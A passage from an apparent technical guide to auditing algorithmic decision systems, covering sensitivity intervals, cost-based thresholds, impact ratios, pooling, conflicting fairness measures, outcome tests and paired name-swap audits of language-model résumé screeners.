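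The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends more on the number of positive cases than on the size of the test. The fraud model's 90% sensitivity is based on 100 frauds, so the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. With only 2,000 claims and 20 frauds, it would run from about 70% to 97%.

Bootstrap intervals can be badly misleading when there are very few positive cases. Dutta and colleagues report 1,397 admissions to maternity wards, with one sepsis case under each of two definitions. The AUC is 0.04 under one definition (interval 0.03 to 0.05) and 0.80 under the other (interval 0.78 to 0.81). Both intervals are narrow, but each depends on a single patient with sepsis, and resampling can't show how the model would score a different patient with sepsis.

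Confidence intervals also can't account for wrong labels or a change of site. Michigan's interval for the first Epic model was 0.62 to 0.64, far outside the range Epic had reported.

### Setting the threshold by the costs of errors

Suppose the lender earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $4,500 on a default. It breaks even on applicants whose chance of repaying is

loss / (loss + gain) = 4,500 / (4,500 + 500) = 0.90

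The lender's threshold of 0.90 therefore suits these costs if the scores are well calibrated. Only 80% of the borrowers to whom Vendor 2 gives a score of 0.92 repay, so the lender would lose an average of $500 on each of them. The calculation also leaves out the harm to applicants who are refused but would have repaid.

The same reasoning applies in medicine. For the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues explain that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one that treats a cancer. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, so an auditor shouldn't expect a single correct threshold. The developers of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital system that Eticas audited, preferred false alarms to missed cases. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the system predicted death for 31.2% of men, but 17.4% died.

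Some developers choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity minus the false positive rate, the Youden index. Van Calster and colleagues advise against this because it treats missed cases and false alarms as equally important, which they rarely are. They recommend a measure called net benefit, which weights false positives by their harm relative to the benefit of a true positive, then subtracts them from the true positives. If the benefits agency would accept 19 needless investigations to find one fraud, the fraud model's net benefit is 90 − 990 / 19 ≈ 38 frauds per 10,000 claims. If it would accept only nine, the net benefit is 90 − 990 / 9 = −20, and the agency would do better not to use the flags.

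### Comparing the model with what it replaces

A precision of 8.3% may still be an improvement on the old process. Suppose the agency's existing rules flag 300 of the 10,000 claims and find 30 frauds. The model finds 90, but it creates more than three times as much work. For a fair comparison, the auditor should look at the 300 claims the model scores highest. If they include 60 frauds, the model finds twice as many as the rules do with the same number of investigations.

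Both processes should be tested on the same cases. Wong and colleagues did this by leaving Epic's first version running in the background while the second sent the alerts.

Sepsis models also have to be compared with clinicians, who recognise many cases themselves. Among the 2,552 sepsis patients in the Michigan study, the first version flagged only 183 (7%) whom clinicians had not treated in time. The second version does better. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the clinicians' first relevant order, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03, and the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they cut off the scores at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when they used the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis.

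When a model is already in use, its alerts can also affect the labels used to test it. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert can make the patient more likely to be labeled as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because recorded sepsis rates hardly changed after the launch. A silent test like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids this problem.

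Selective labels make it harder to compare a model with loan officers or judges. If the officers or judges also know things that aren't in the data, an auditor may be able to give only a range for how much better or worse the model would do, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better results for patients. Dutta and colleagues cite one hospital study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts from Epic's model began. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

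## Measuring differences between groups

A model can predict well on average and still reject one group far more often than another, or make most of its mistakes on that group. An auditor can measure such differences in several ways. The results often disagree, sometimes because the auditor combined decisions that should be analyzed separately, and sometimes because the methods measure different things.

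### The impact ratio and the z-test

An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The usual benchmark is four-fifths, or 0.80, which comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978. Under the current text, federal agencies will generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024). The guidelines cover employment, but auditors use the ratio elsewhere too. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as the most common way to assess the fairness of algorithmic lending.

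A low ratio can arise by chance. The two-sample z-test compares the gap between two selection rates with the random variation to expect if the true rates were equal:

z = (B's rate − A's rate) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/number in A + 1/number in B))

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined. For the invented lender's product X, p is 1,100 / 3,000 = 0.367, the denominator is 0.0187, and z is −0.10 / 0.0187 = −5.4. Auditors usually call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time.

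| Applications | Approved in A | Approved in B | Lower rate / higher rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both products | 60% | 51% | 0.85 | −7.3 |
| Product X | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | −5.4 |
| Product Y | 66.7% | 72% | 0.93 (A is lower) | +3.3 |

The ratio measures the size of a gap, and z measures how hard that gap is to explain by chance. The pooled result passes the benchmark even though its z is the largest of the three. A large z doesn't prove that the true ratio is below 0.80. For product X, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.67 to 0.84, so the auditor can be sure that the lender approves group B less often, but can't be quite as sure that the true ratio is below 0.80.

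### How pooling hides a gap

The lender approves group B less often than group A for product X and more often for product Y. Combining the figures for the two products lets the second gap offset the first.

The pooled figure also depends on which products each group applies for. Half of group B's applications are for product X, which is harder to get, compared with a quarter of group A's. If group B had applied for the two products in the same proportions as group A, the lender would have approved 61.5% of B's applications, compared with 60% of A's. The pooled gap would have disappeared, but the ratio for product X would still have been 0.75.

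Pooling can also create a gap. If the lender approved both groups at the same rate for each product, 40% for X and 66.7% for Y, its pooled rates would still be 60% for A and 53% for B. The auditor should calculate the ratio separately for each product and then find out why so many members of B apply for X. The lender's website or staff may be steering them to it.

### The pymetrics study

The best evidence on pooling comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could remove confidential information from the paper before publication but could not veto the findings.

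Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. The employer makes the final decision, but a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, so the researchers assume that applicants without a recommendation are very likely to be rejected.

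A position counted as having adverse impact on a racial group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.80 and the z-test was significant. The analysis included only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
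| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

When all positions are pooled, every group passes easily. Grouping the positions by occupation still hides most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 15 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact before correction.

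The last column of the table corrects for the number of tests. At a 5% error rate, 772 tests would produce about 39 false alarms even if no position had a real gap. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. It converts each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large by chance, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five tests, it compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and counts that result and all those before it as significant. If the p-values were 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the first three results would be significant. The fourth would be significant on its own, but it exceeds its limit of 0.04.

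The corrected figure is the better estimate of how widespread the problem is. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single suspicious position.

In the corrected results, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black people, and 25.9% of applications from Black applicants went to such positions. A news summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), mistakenly gives the second figure as a share of applicants. The two shares differ because people can apply more than once. If applications to these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have been recommended. The number is higher for Asian applicants, at 29,320, because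 far more of them applied.

An earlier study by the company's own researchers was much more favourable. It covered 60 models that screened about 400,000 candidates, and reported an average ratio of 0.93 between Black and White candidates. An average can obscure the same kind of gap as a pooled rate. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so some of those models probably fell below 0.80 too. The earlier study also covered far fewer positions.

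Missing data limit the newer study. About 60% of the records don't include race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. For Black applicants, the researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions. They expect they undercounted the affected positions and people, which is likely because positions without enough data can't be counted. But the percentages from the tested positions could be too high or too low for the untested ones, where employers may differ in other ways.

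The study doesn't establish why the gaps arose. The models never received applicants' names or race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. In Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She adds that the employees used as training examples were probably not very diverse. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't say whether any employer broke the law.

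The researchers looked at individuals as well as groups. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The average rejection rate was 42%. If four employers each rejected applicants independently at that rate, about 3% of applicants would be rejected by all four. The researchers' more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate, was also lower than the observed figures. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

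This could simply mean that some people apply only for jobs that don't suit them. To check, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the simulation limited applicants to models that had assessed similar people, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. An impact ratio can't detect this harm, because a vendor could reject the same people everywhere and still recommend every racial group at the same rate.

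### Small groups and combinations of characteristics

Even 30 people per group is a small sample. Suppose that, in the long run, a model recommends half of the applicants in each of two groups. With 30 applicants from each, chance alone will push one group's ratio below 0.80 more than a third of the time. The z-test prevents most of these false alarms, but it also misses real gaps. If the model recommended 15 of 30 applicants from one group and 9 of 30 from the other, the ratio would be 0.60, but z would be only −1.6.

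*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate in tasks such as hiring, calculated 34 ratios comparing groups, and one was below 0.80. In that case, the model selected 50% of the candidates with names typical of White men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. Because the calculation used only 24 invented profiles, the paper treats the result as a reason to look further.

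When the numbers are small, the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. This helps only if the procedure was the same. An auditor who pools three years of decisions made by three versions of a model runs the risks described above.

Combining characteristics makes groups smaller still, but it can reveal gaps that don't appear when each characteristic is tested separately. Suppose an employer selects 60% of the women and 40% of the men in group A, and 40% of the women and 60% of the men in group B. If all four subgroups are the same size, women and men have equal selection rates, and so do A and B, but women in B have an impact ratio of 0.67.

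In the pymetrics data, only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on women. The equivalent share was 44% for Black women and 35% for Black men, both well above the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole.

Part of that increase probably comes from the method, which compares each subgroup's rate with the highest subgroup rate. That highest rate tends to rise with the number of subgroups. White women and White men had almost identical overall recommendation rates, but their average ratios across positions were 0.91 and 0.92, compared with 0.96 for White applicants as a whole. Auditors who report results for subgroups should therefore name the comparison group and give the selection rates as well as the ratios.

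### Arguments over the four-fifths benchmark

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to the way computer scientists have adopted the benchmark. Popular software packages calculate the ratio and label it "disparate impact", which is a body of US law on practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. In a disparate impact case, a court considers statistical evidence, whether the practice serves a business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The four-fifths rule is a quick check for regulators with limited resources, and courts give more weight to significance tests.

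Some of these packages also depart from the guidelines by dividing by the majority group's rate instead of the highest rate of any group. At the invented lender, A is the majority, so this version would give B a ratio of 1.08 for product Y and fail to flag A as the group selected less often.

Watkins and colleagues also point out that comparing refusal rates gives a different result from comparing approval rates. If a lender refuses 2% of one group and 10% of another, the approval ratio is 90 / 98 = 0.92, which passes, although the lender refuses the second group five times as often.

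Defenders of the ratio reply that significance tests can flag trivial differences when samples are large. With 100,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 60% and 59% give a statistically significant z of 4.6, but few people would call that gap serious. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) uses the ratio for this reason, as its samples run to thousands. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) acknowledges that the rule is intuitively appealing and easy to calculate, but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use.

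The guidelines address much of this dispute. They allow agencies to act on a smaller gap that is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and to disregard a larger one based on small numbers. They also let agencies infer adverse impact if an employer kept no records and employs unusually few members of the group. An auditor who uses 0.80 as a strict pass mark is applying a cruder rule than the one in the guidelines.

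A fixed threshold also encourages vendors to aim for it. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) found that the rule significantly influences how vendors build their tools. Aiming for the threshold can reduce real gaps, but it makes a vendor's own passing score weak evidence, particularly if the vendor chose which decisions to pool. New York City's audit rule appears to permit pooling across employers.

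The EEOC may soon withdraw the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency listed the withdrawal among its plans in July 2026, though the listing did not itself change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

### Why fairness measures conflict

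Selection rates say nothing about whether the decisions were right. Two groups of applicants may differ in how many would repay a loan or do a job well, so researchers have proposed other measures. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, uses the impact ratio alongside the gap in true positive rates, which compares how often the system selects qualified people from each group. Most proposals belong to one of three families:

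- **Equal selection rates:** the system selects the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** it wrongly flags the same share of honest people in each group, and misses the same share of true cases.
- **Equal calibration:** a given score means the same chance of repaying in each group. For a yes-or-no flag, the nearest equivalent is equal precision.

These requirements conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning the outcome really is more common in one of them. Suppose a benefits agency receives 3,000 claims from each of two groups, and fraud accounts for 20% of the claims in group A and 40% in group B. In both groups, the agency's model has a precision of 60% and misses 30% of the fraudulent claims.

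| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 600 | 1,200 |
| Frauds flagged | 420 | 840 |
| Honest claims flagged | 280 | 560 |
| Precision | 420 / 700 = 60% | 840 / 1,400 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 280 / 2,400 = 11.7% | 560 / 1,800 = 31.1% |
| All claims flagged | 23.3% | 46.7% |

An honest claimant in group B is almost three times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. Nobody has to treat the groups differently for this to happen. Group B has twice as many frauds to catch, and at 60% precision every three correct flags come with two false ones. Those false flags then fall on a smaller number of honest people. The general formula is:

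false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

When precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rate depends only on the base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. The agency could equalise the error rates instead. With an 11.7% false positive rate and a 30% miss rate in both groups, the model would wrongly flag 210 honest people in B. Its precision there would be 80%, and a flagged person's chance of being honest would differ between the groups.

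Equal selection rates don't solve the problem either. If the agency flagged only 23.3% of claims in B (700 claims), it would miss at least 500 of the 1,200 frauds, even if every flag were correct.

The same conflict applies to scores. If fraud scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals that group's base rate. If the base rates are 20% and 40%, and both groups have the same average score f for fraudulent claims and h for honest claims, then 0.2f + 0.8h = 0.2 and 0.4f + 0.6h = 0.4. The only solution is f = 1 and h = 0, which requires a model that never makes a mistake. Real models make mistakes, so when base rates differ, calibrated scores can have the same average across groups for honest claims or for fraudulent claims, but not for both.

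### Choosing a measure for a decision

Under US hiring law, an investigator first compares the groups' selection rates. This doesn't require knowing who would have performed well, which often nobody knows, as in the pymetrics study. The employer can then justify a gap by showing that its procedure predicts job performance. However, a raw gap may reflect real differences between applicants. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) argues that the ideal comparison is between similarly qualified people from each group.

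Comparing similar people is difficult. An auditor who adjusts for income but not for debts may find discrimination where there is none or miss real discrimination. Coots and colleagues add that if a model doesn't use race, an auditor who adjusts for all its inputs will always find no effect of race, even if the model misjudges one group's risk.

The case for equal error rates is strongest when a false flag does serious harm, such as stopping a family's benefits. An honest claimant in group B can fairly object that fraud by others in her group makes her more likely to be investigated. But error rates depend on the mix of people in each group as well as on how the agency treats them, so the agency could apply one standard to everyone and still produce different error rates.

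A third position is that everyone should face the same threshold on an accurate estimate of risk. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) follows the economist Gary Becker in defining discrimination as a double standard, where one group needs a better chance of repaying than another to get a loan. A common threshold suits lending because lenders have a legitimate interest in repayment, and US courts accept creditworthiness as a reason for different outcomes.

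Even with calibrated scores, a single threshold can exclude a whole group, as in the earlier example of borrowers whose short credit histories all looked alike. Gaebler and Goel mention redlining, in which lenders ignored signs that individual applicants were creditworthy to justify refusing loans to racial minorities.

Calibration and error rates both depend on the labels. If investigators have searched harder for fraud in group B, its recorded base rate will be too high, and a model that looks calibrated will overstate the group's risk. Selection rates avoid this problem because they are calculated without the labels, so an auditor who distrusts the labels should give them more weight. Error rates and calibration are more informative when the labels are sound. Publishing all three lets readers see how each group fares under each measure.

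### What repayment rates can show

A lender knows whether its approved borrowers repaid. Suppose that for one loan product, 90% of approved borrowers in group A repay and 95% in group B. This suggests that the lender applies a stricter standard to B, because if it approves only the safest applicants from B and accepts riskier ones from A, its borrowers from B will repay more often. Researchers call this comparison an outcome test. It doesn't require outcomes for refused applicants, so it partly avoids the problem of selective labels.

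The inference can fail because a repayment rate is an average over everyone approved, while the lender's standard is the lowest chance of repayment it would accept. This is the problem of inframarginality. In the following example, the lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, whatever their group. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and the last two columns show two possible versions of group B.

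| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B, mostly safe | Group B, more divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 400 | 780 | 390 |
| 82% | 400 | 180 | 90 |
| 60% | 200 | 40 | 520 |
| Approved | 80% | 96% | 48% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 95% | 95% |

In both versions, borrowers from B repay more often although the standard is the same. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) concluded from 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina that such differences can mislead researchers in practice. It proposed estimating each group's threshold and spread of risk together. Gaebler and Goel object that the estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the spread.

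One recommendation is to compare approval rates as well as repayment rates, and to infer that the lender held group B to a stricter standard only if its members are approved less often and repay more often than the other group's. If the lender applies the same standard to both groups and group B is mostly safe borrowers, this rule correctly finds no stricter standard, because the lender approves more of B's members.

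Suppose the lender does not hold B to a stricter standard than A. If B's applicants are safer overall, the lender should approve at least as large a share of them. If they are riskier overall, those it approves should repay no more often than A's. So if B has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, that suggests the lender is holding B to a stricter standard.

The argument assumes that as the chance of repaying rises, B's share of the applicants with that chance either keeps rising or keeps falling. The more divided version of group B violates this assumption because it has many very safe and many very risky applicants but few in between. The combined test then wrongly finds discrimination. Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption with data on online loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops, and found that it approximately held. However, they had to estimate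 the risks from incomplete data. For example, they had repayment records only for people who received loans. When they applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, it indicated widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

At the invented lender, product X meets both conditions. The lender approved 40% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B, and 90% of approved borrowers in A repaid, compared with 95% in B. With 800 approved borrowers in A and 300 in B, the repayment gap has a z-score of 2.6. The auditor would have good reason to suspect that the lender held B to a stricter standard, and should next check whether B's applicants are unusually divided between safe and risky.

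When lenders charge riskier borrowers more, an auditor can compare profits instead of repayment rates. If the lender estimates risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to each group should earn about the same. Coots and colleagues tested this on 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019, with race and sex inferred from names and other data. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. So women seem to have paid too much interest for their level of risk, while men and Black borrowers seem to have paid too little.

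Poor calibration is a more likely cause of the unequal profits than risk aversion. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers built a model from the same data without race or sex. This model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and sex corrected both errors, but US fair lending law forbids lenders to use them. A risk-averse lender might demand higher returns from riskier groups, but the platform had set higher target returns for Black borrowers and for men, which would have produced gaps in the opposite direction.

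## Testing with constructed cases

Groups of real applicants differ in many ways, so a gap in their outcomes doesn't show what caused it. An auditor can isolate one possible cause by inventing two applications that are identical except for one signal, such as the applicant's name, and submitting both. If, across many such pairs, the system favours one version more often than chance would explain, the signal is affecting its decisions. This is called a paired or counterfactual test, and the auditor needs only query access to run it.

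The method comes from research on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces it to a 2004 experiment in which two economists answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

### Building the pairs

1. Write base applications that contain no clues to identity, for both qualified and unqualified applicants. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, point out that a test with only qualified applicants can't show whether a system wrongly promotes people from one group. Most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.
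2. Choose one signal and many ways to express it, because any single name has associations of its own. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each combination of race and sex.
3. Create the versions and compare the files by computer to confirm that nothing else has changed.
4. Submit each version separately and in random order, with the instructions and settings that the deployer uses.
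5. Compare the results within each pair, using a measure and tolerance chosen in advance. If one submission fails, drop the whole pair.

One part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) shows why the last precaution matters. Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall by 0.32 points when the instructions were reworded, but the two groups had received different applications. The effect shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared the same applications.

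Auditors can add a version of the case with no name to see whether one group gains or the other loses. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model rated an underqualified résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Auditors can also plant a known disparity in the data and check that the analysis finds it. Otherwise, a result of "no bias" may only mean that the test was too weak to detect any.

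### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of résumés to a screening system, with names typical of group A on one version and of group B on the other.

| | B version advanced | B version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A version advanced | 520 | 48 |
| A version rejected | 27 | 405 |

The system advanced 56.8% of the A versions and 54.7% of the B versions. In 925 pairs both versions got the same decision, so only the other 75, the discordant pairs, can show which group the system favours. If the name made no difference, these should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

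χ² = (|48 − 27| − 1)² / (48 + 27) = 400 / 75 = 5.3

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The ordinary z-test for two selection rates would give a z of only 0.9 here, because it treats the versions as 2,000 unrelated people. The paired test is more sensitive because both versions have the same qualifications. It can also detect gaps far too small to fail the four-fifths benchmark, like the one here, where the impact ratio is 0.96.

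The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job advertisement, so they also calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole advertisements.

### Audits of language models that screen applicants

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen large language models with 24,024 pairs each, using 6,006 real US job advertisements. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. These are five of the results:

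| Model | "Yes" answers | "Yes" to White name only | "Yes" to Black name only | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 in favour of White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 1.60 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16, not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | 0.14, not significant |

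GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White names. Seven of the thirteen later models favoured Black names even after correction for the number of tests, and the other six showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their comparison includes only one older model. The finding about newer models is therefore much better supported than the claim of a general reversal.

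*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found much larger gaps in the same direction. With short prompts that warned against discrimination, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models never mentioned race or gender in their written reasons, so an auditor who read only those reasons would have missed the bias.

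Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear bias when they sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero. However, they used only 12 base profiles for each kind of decision. One of their models, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, and averaging over five models could hide a gap of that size in one of them.

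Studies can even find opposite effects in the same model. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini advanced women 1.85 points more often than men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%; the difference for GPT-4o-mini was about 1%.

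The two studies measured different outputs, and the résumé versions also differed in more than gender. To imitate real résumés, Keita and colleagues had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". They ran a further test on 300 résumés to separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. For GPT-4o-mini, the name, title and pronouns had no clear effect, while the male-coded wording raised the estimate by 1.0% to 1.5%. For the three other models tested, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but the effect was clear in only one of the three when it played a senior expert.

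The order of the candidates also affects the results. When Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked four candidates together, the first one listed gained 0.11 places, as much as any demographic effect on the rankings. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found the opposite tendency in four other models, which chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. If a system compares candidates side by side, the auditor should submit them in every order. A published audit of the same model is a poor substitute for testing the deployer's own configuration, because the prompt and the type of output can change the result considerably.

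### Testing what should and shouldn't change a decision

A system that gives every applicant a score of 0.88 would pass every paired test in which the results should match, so the auditor also needs pairs whose results should differ. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model's average score for the résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model shortlisted both versions every time when prompted for a yes-or-no decision.

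Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of candidates in which one had all the other's qualifications and more. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 50% to 59%, mostly because it often chose neither.

A stability test makes changes that should not matter. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, padded résumés with redundant text, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose and simulated file-conversion errors, while keeping the qualifications the same. They then scored the résumés and calculated:

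flip rate = comparisons between two candidates whose result changed / all comparisons

The flip rate was 28.5% to 45.6% for six small open models. Some of these comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, where a tiny change in score counts as a flip. Even so, the model that best identified the stronger candidate had a flip rate of 29.6%. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar problem in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*. Crystal, a commercial personality test, often gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text.

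For numerical inputs, the auditor can vary one field across its range and keep the rest fixed. At the invented lender, the results for one applicant might be:

| Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.84 | Refuse |
| $40,000 | 0.88 | Send to officer |
| $50,000 | 0.91 | Approve |
| $60,000 | 0.87 | Send to officer |
| $70,000 | 0.93 | Approve |

The applicant does worse with an income of $60,000 than with one of $50,000, which is hard to justify. A few bad loans to people with that income may have distorted the model. Testing incomes in smaller steps would show where the dip begins and ends.

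The auditor should also try extreme but valid values, such as an income of zero for a retired person who lives on savings, or 50 years with one employer. Some software treats zero as a missing value and fills in the median income. The retired applicant would then get a normal-looking score based on an income she doesn't have.

### Measuring repeatability

Language models can answer the same request differently each time. Many auditors set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model pick its most probable next word, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a model marked 60 essays several times at temperature zero, and only about 10% of the marks were the same in every run. Repeatable results can also be wrong. The model's rankings of the essays had a correlation of about 0.85 between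 runs, but only about 0.1 with human markers' rankings.

To measure repeatability, the auditor submits each application many times without changing it. If the system approves an application in 14 of 20 runs and refuses it in 6, then 14 × 6 = 84 of the 190 pairs of runs disagree, or 44%. The auditor averages this rate over all applications and reports it separately for those near the threshold, where disagreement does the most harm.

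If the system produces scores, the auditor can calculate test-retest reliability, which is the correlation between the scores from two runs. Rhea and colleagues cite a standard from psychological testing of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for decisions about individuals. The auditor should also report the average change in score, because the correlation would be perfect even if every score fell by ten points.

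These repeats also give the paired test a baseline. In the 1,000 pairs above, the two versions got different decisions 7.5% of the time. If identical résumés submitted twice differed 7% of the time, most of the disagreement would be random. The 48 to 27 split would still be evidence of bias, because random variation should favour each group about equally often. However, repeating the same 50 résumés 20 times doesn't produce 1,000 independent cases.

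An average gap near zero can hide a lot of instability. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-oss-120b favoured neither race on average, but the counts imply that in about 60% of the résumé pairs where at least one version got a "yes", the other got a "no". Without repeated runs of identical résumés, nobody can tell how much of this came from the names and how much was random.

A name can also reorder candidates without favouring a group. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), researchers gave every invented candidate in a pool the same name, then replaced it with another name for all of them. The top-ranked candidate changed in 17% of trials with 10 candidates and 45.5% of trials with 50. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes, but one model gave two otherwise identical résumés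 scores of 55 and 78.

### What paired tests can miss

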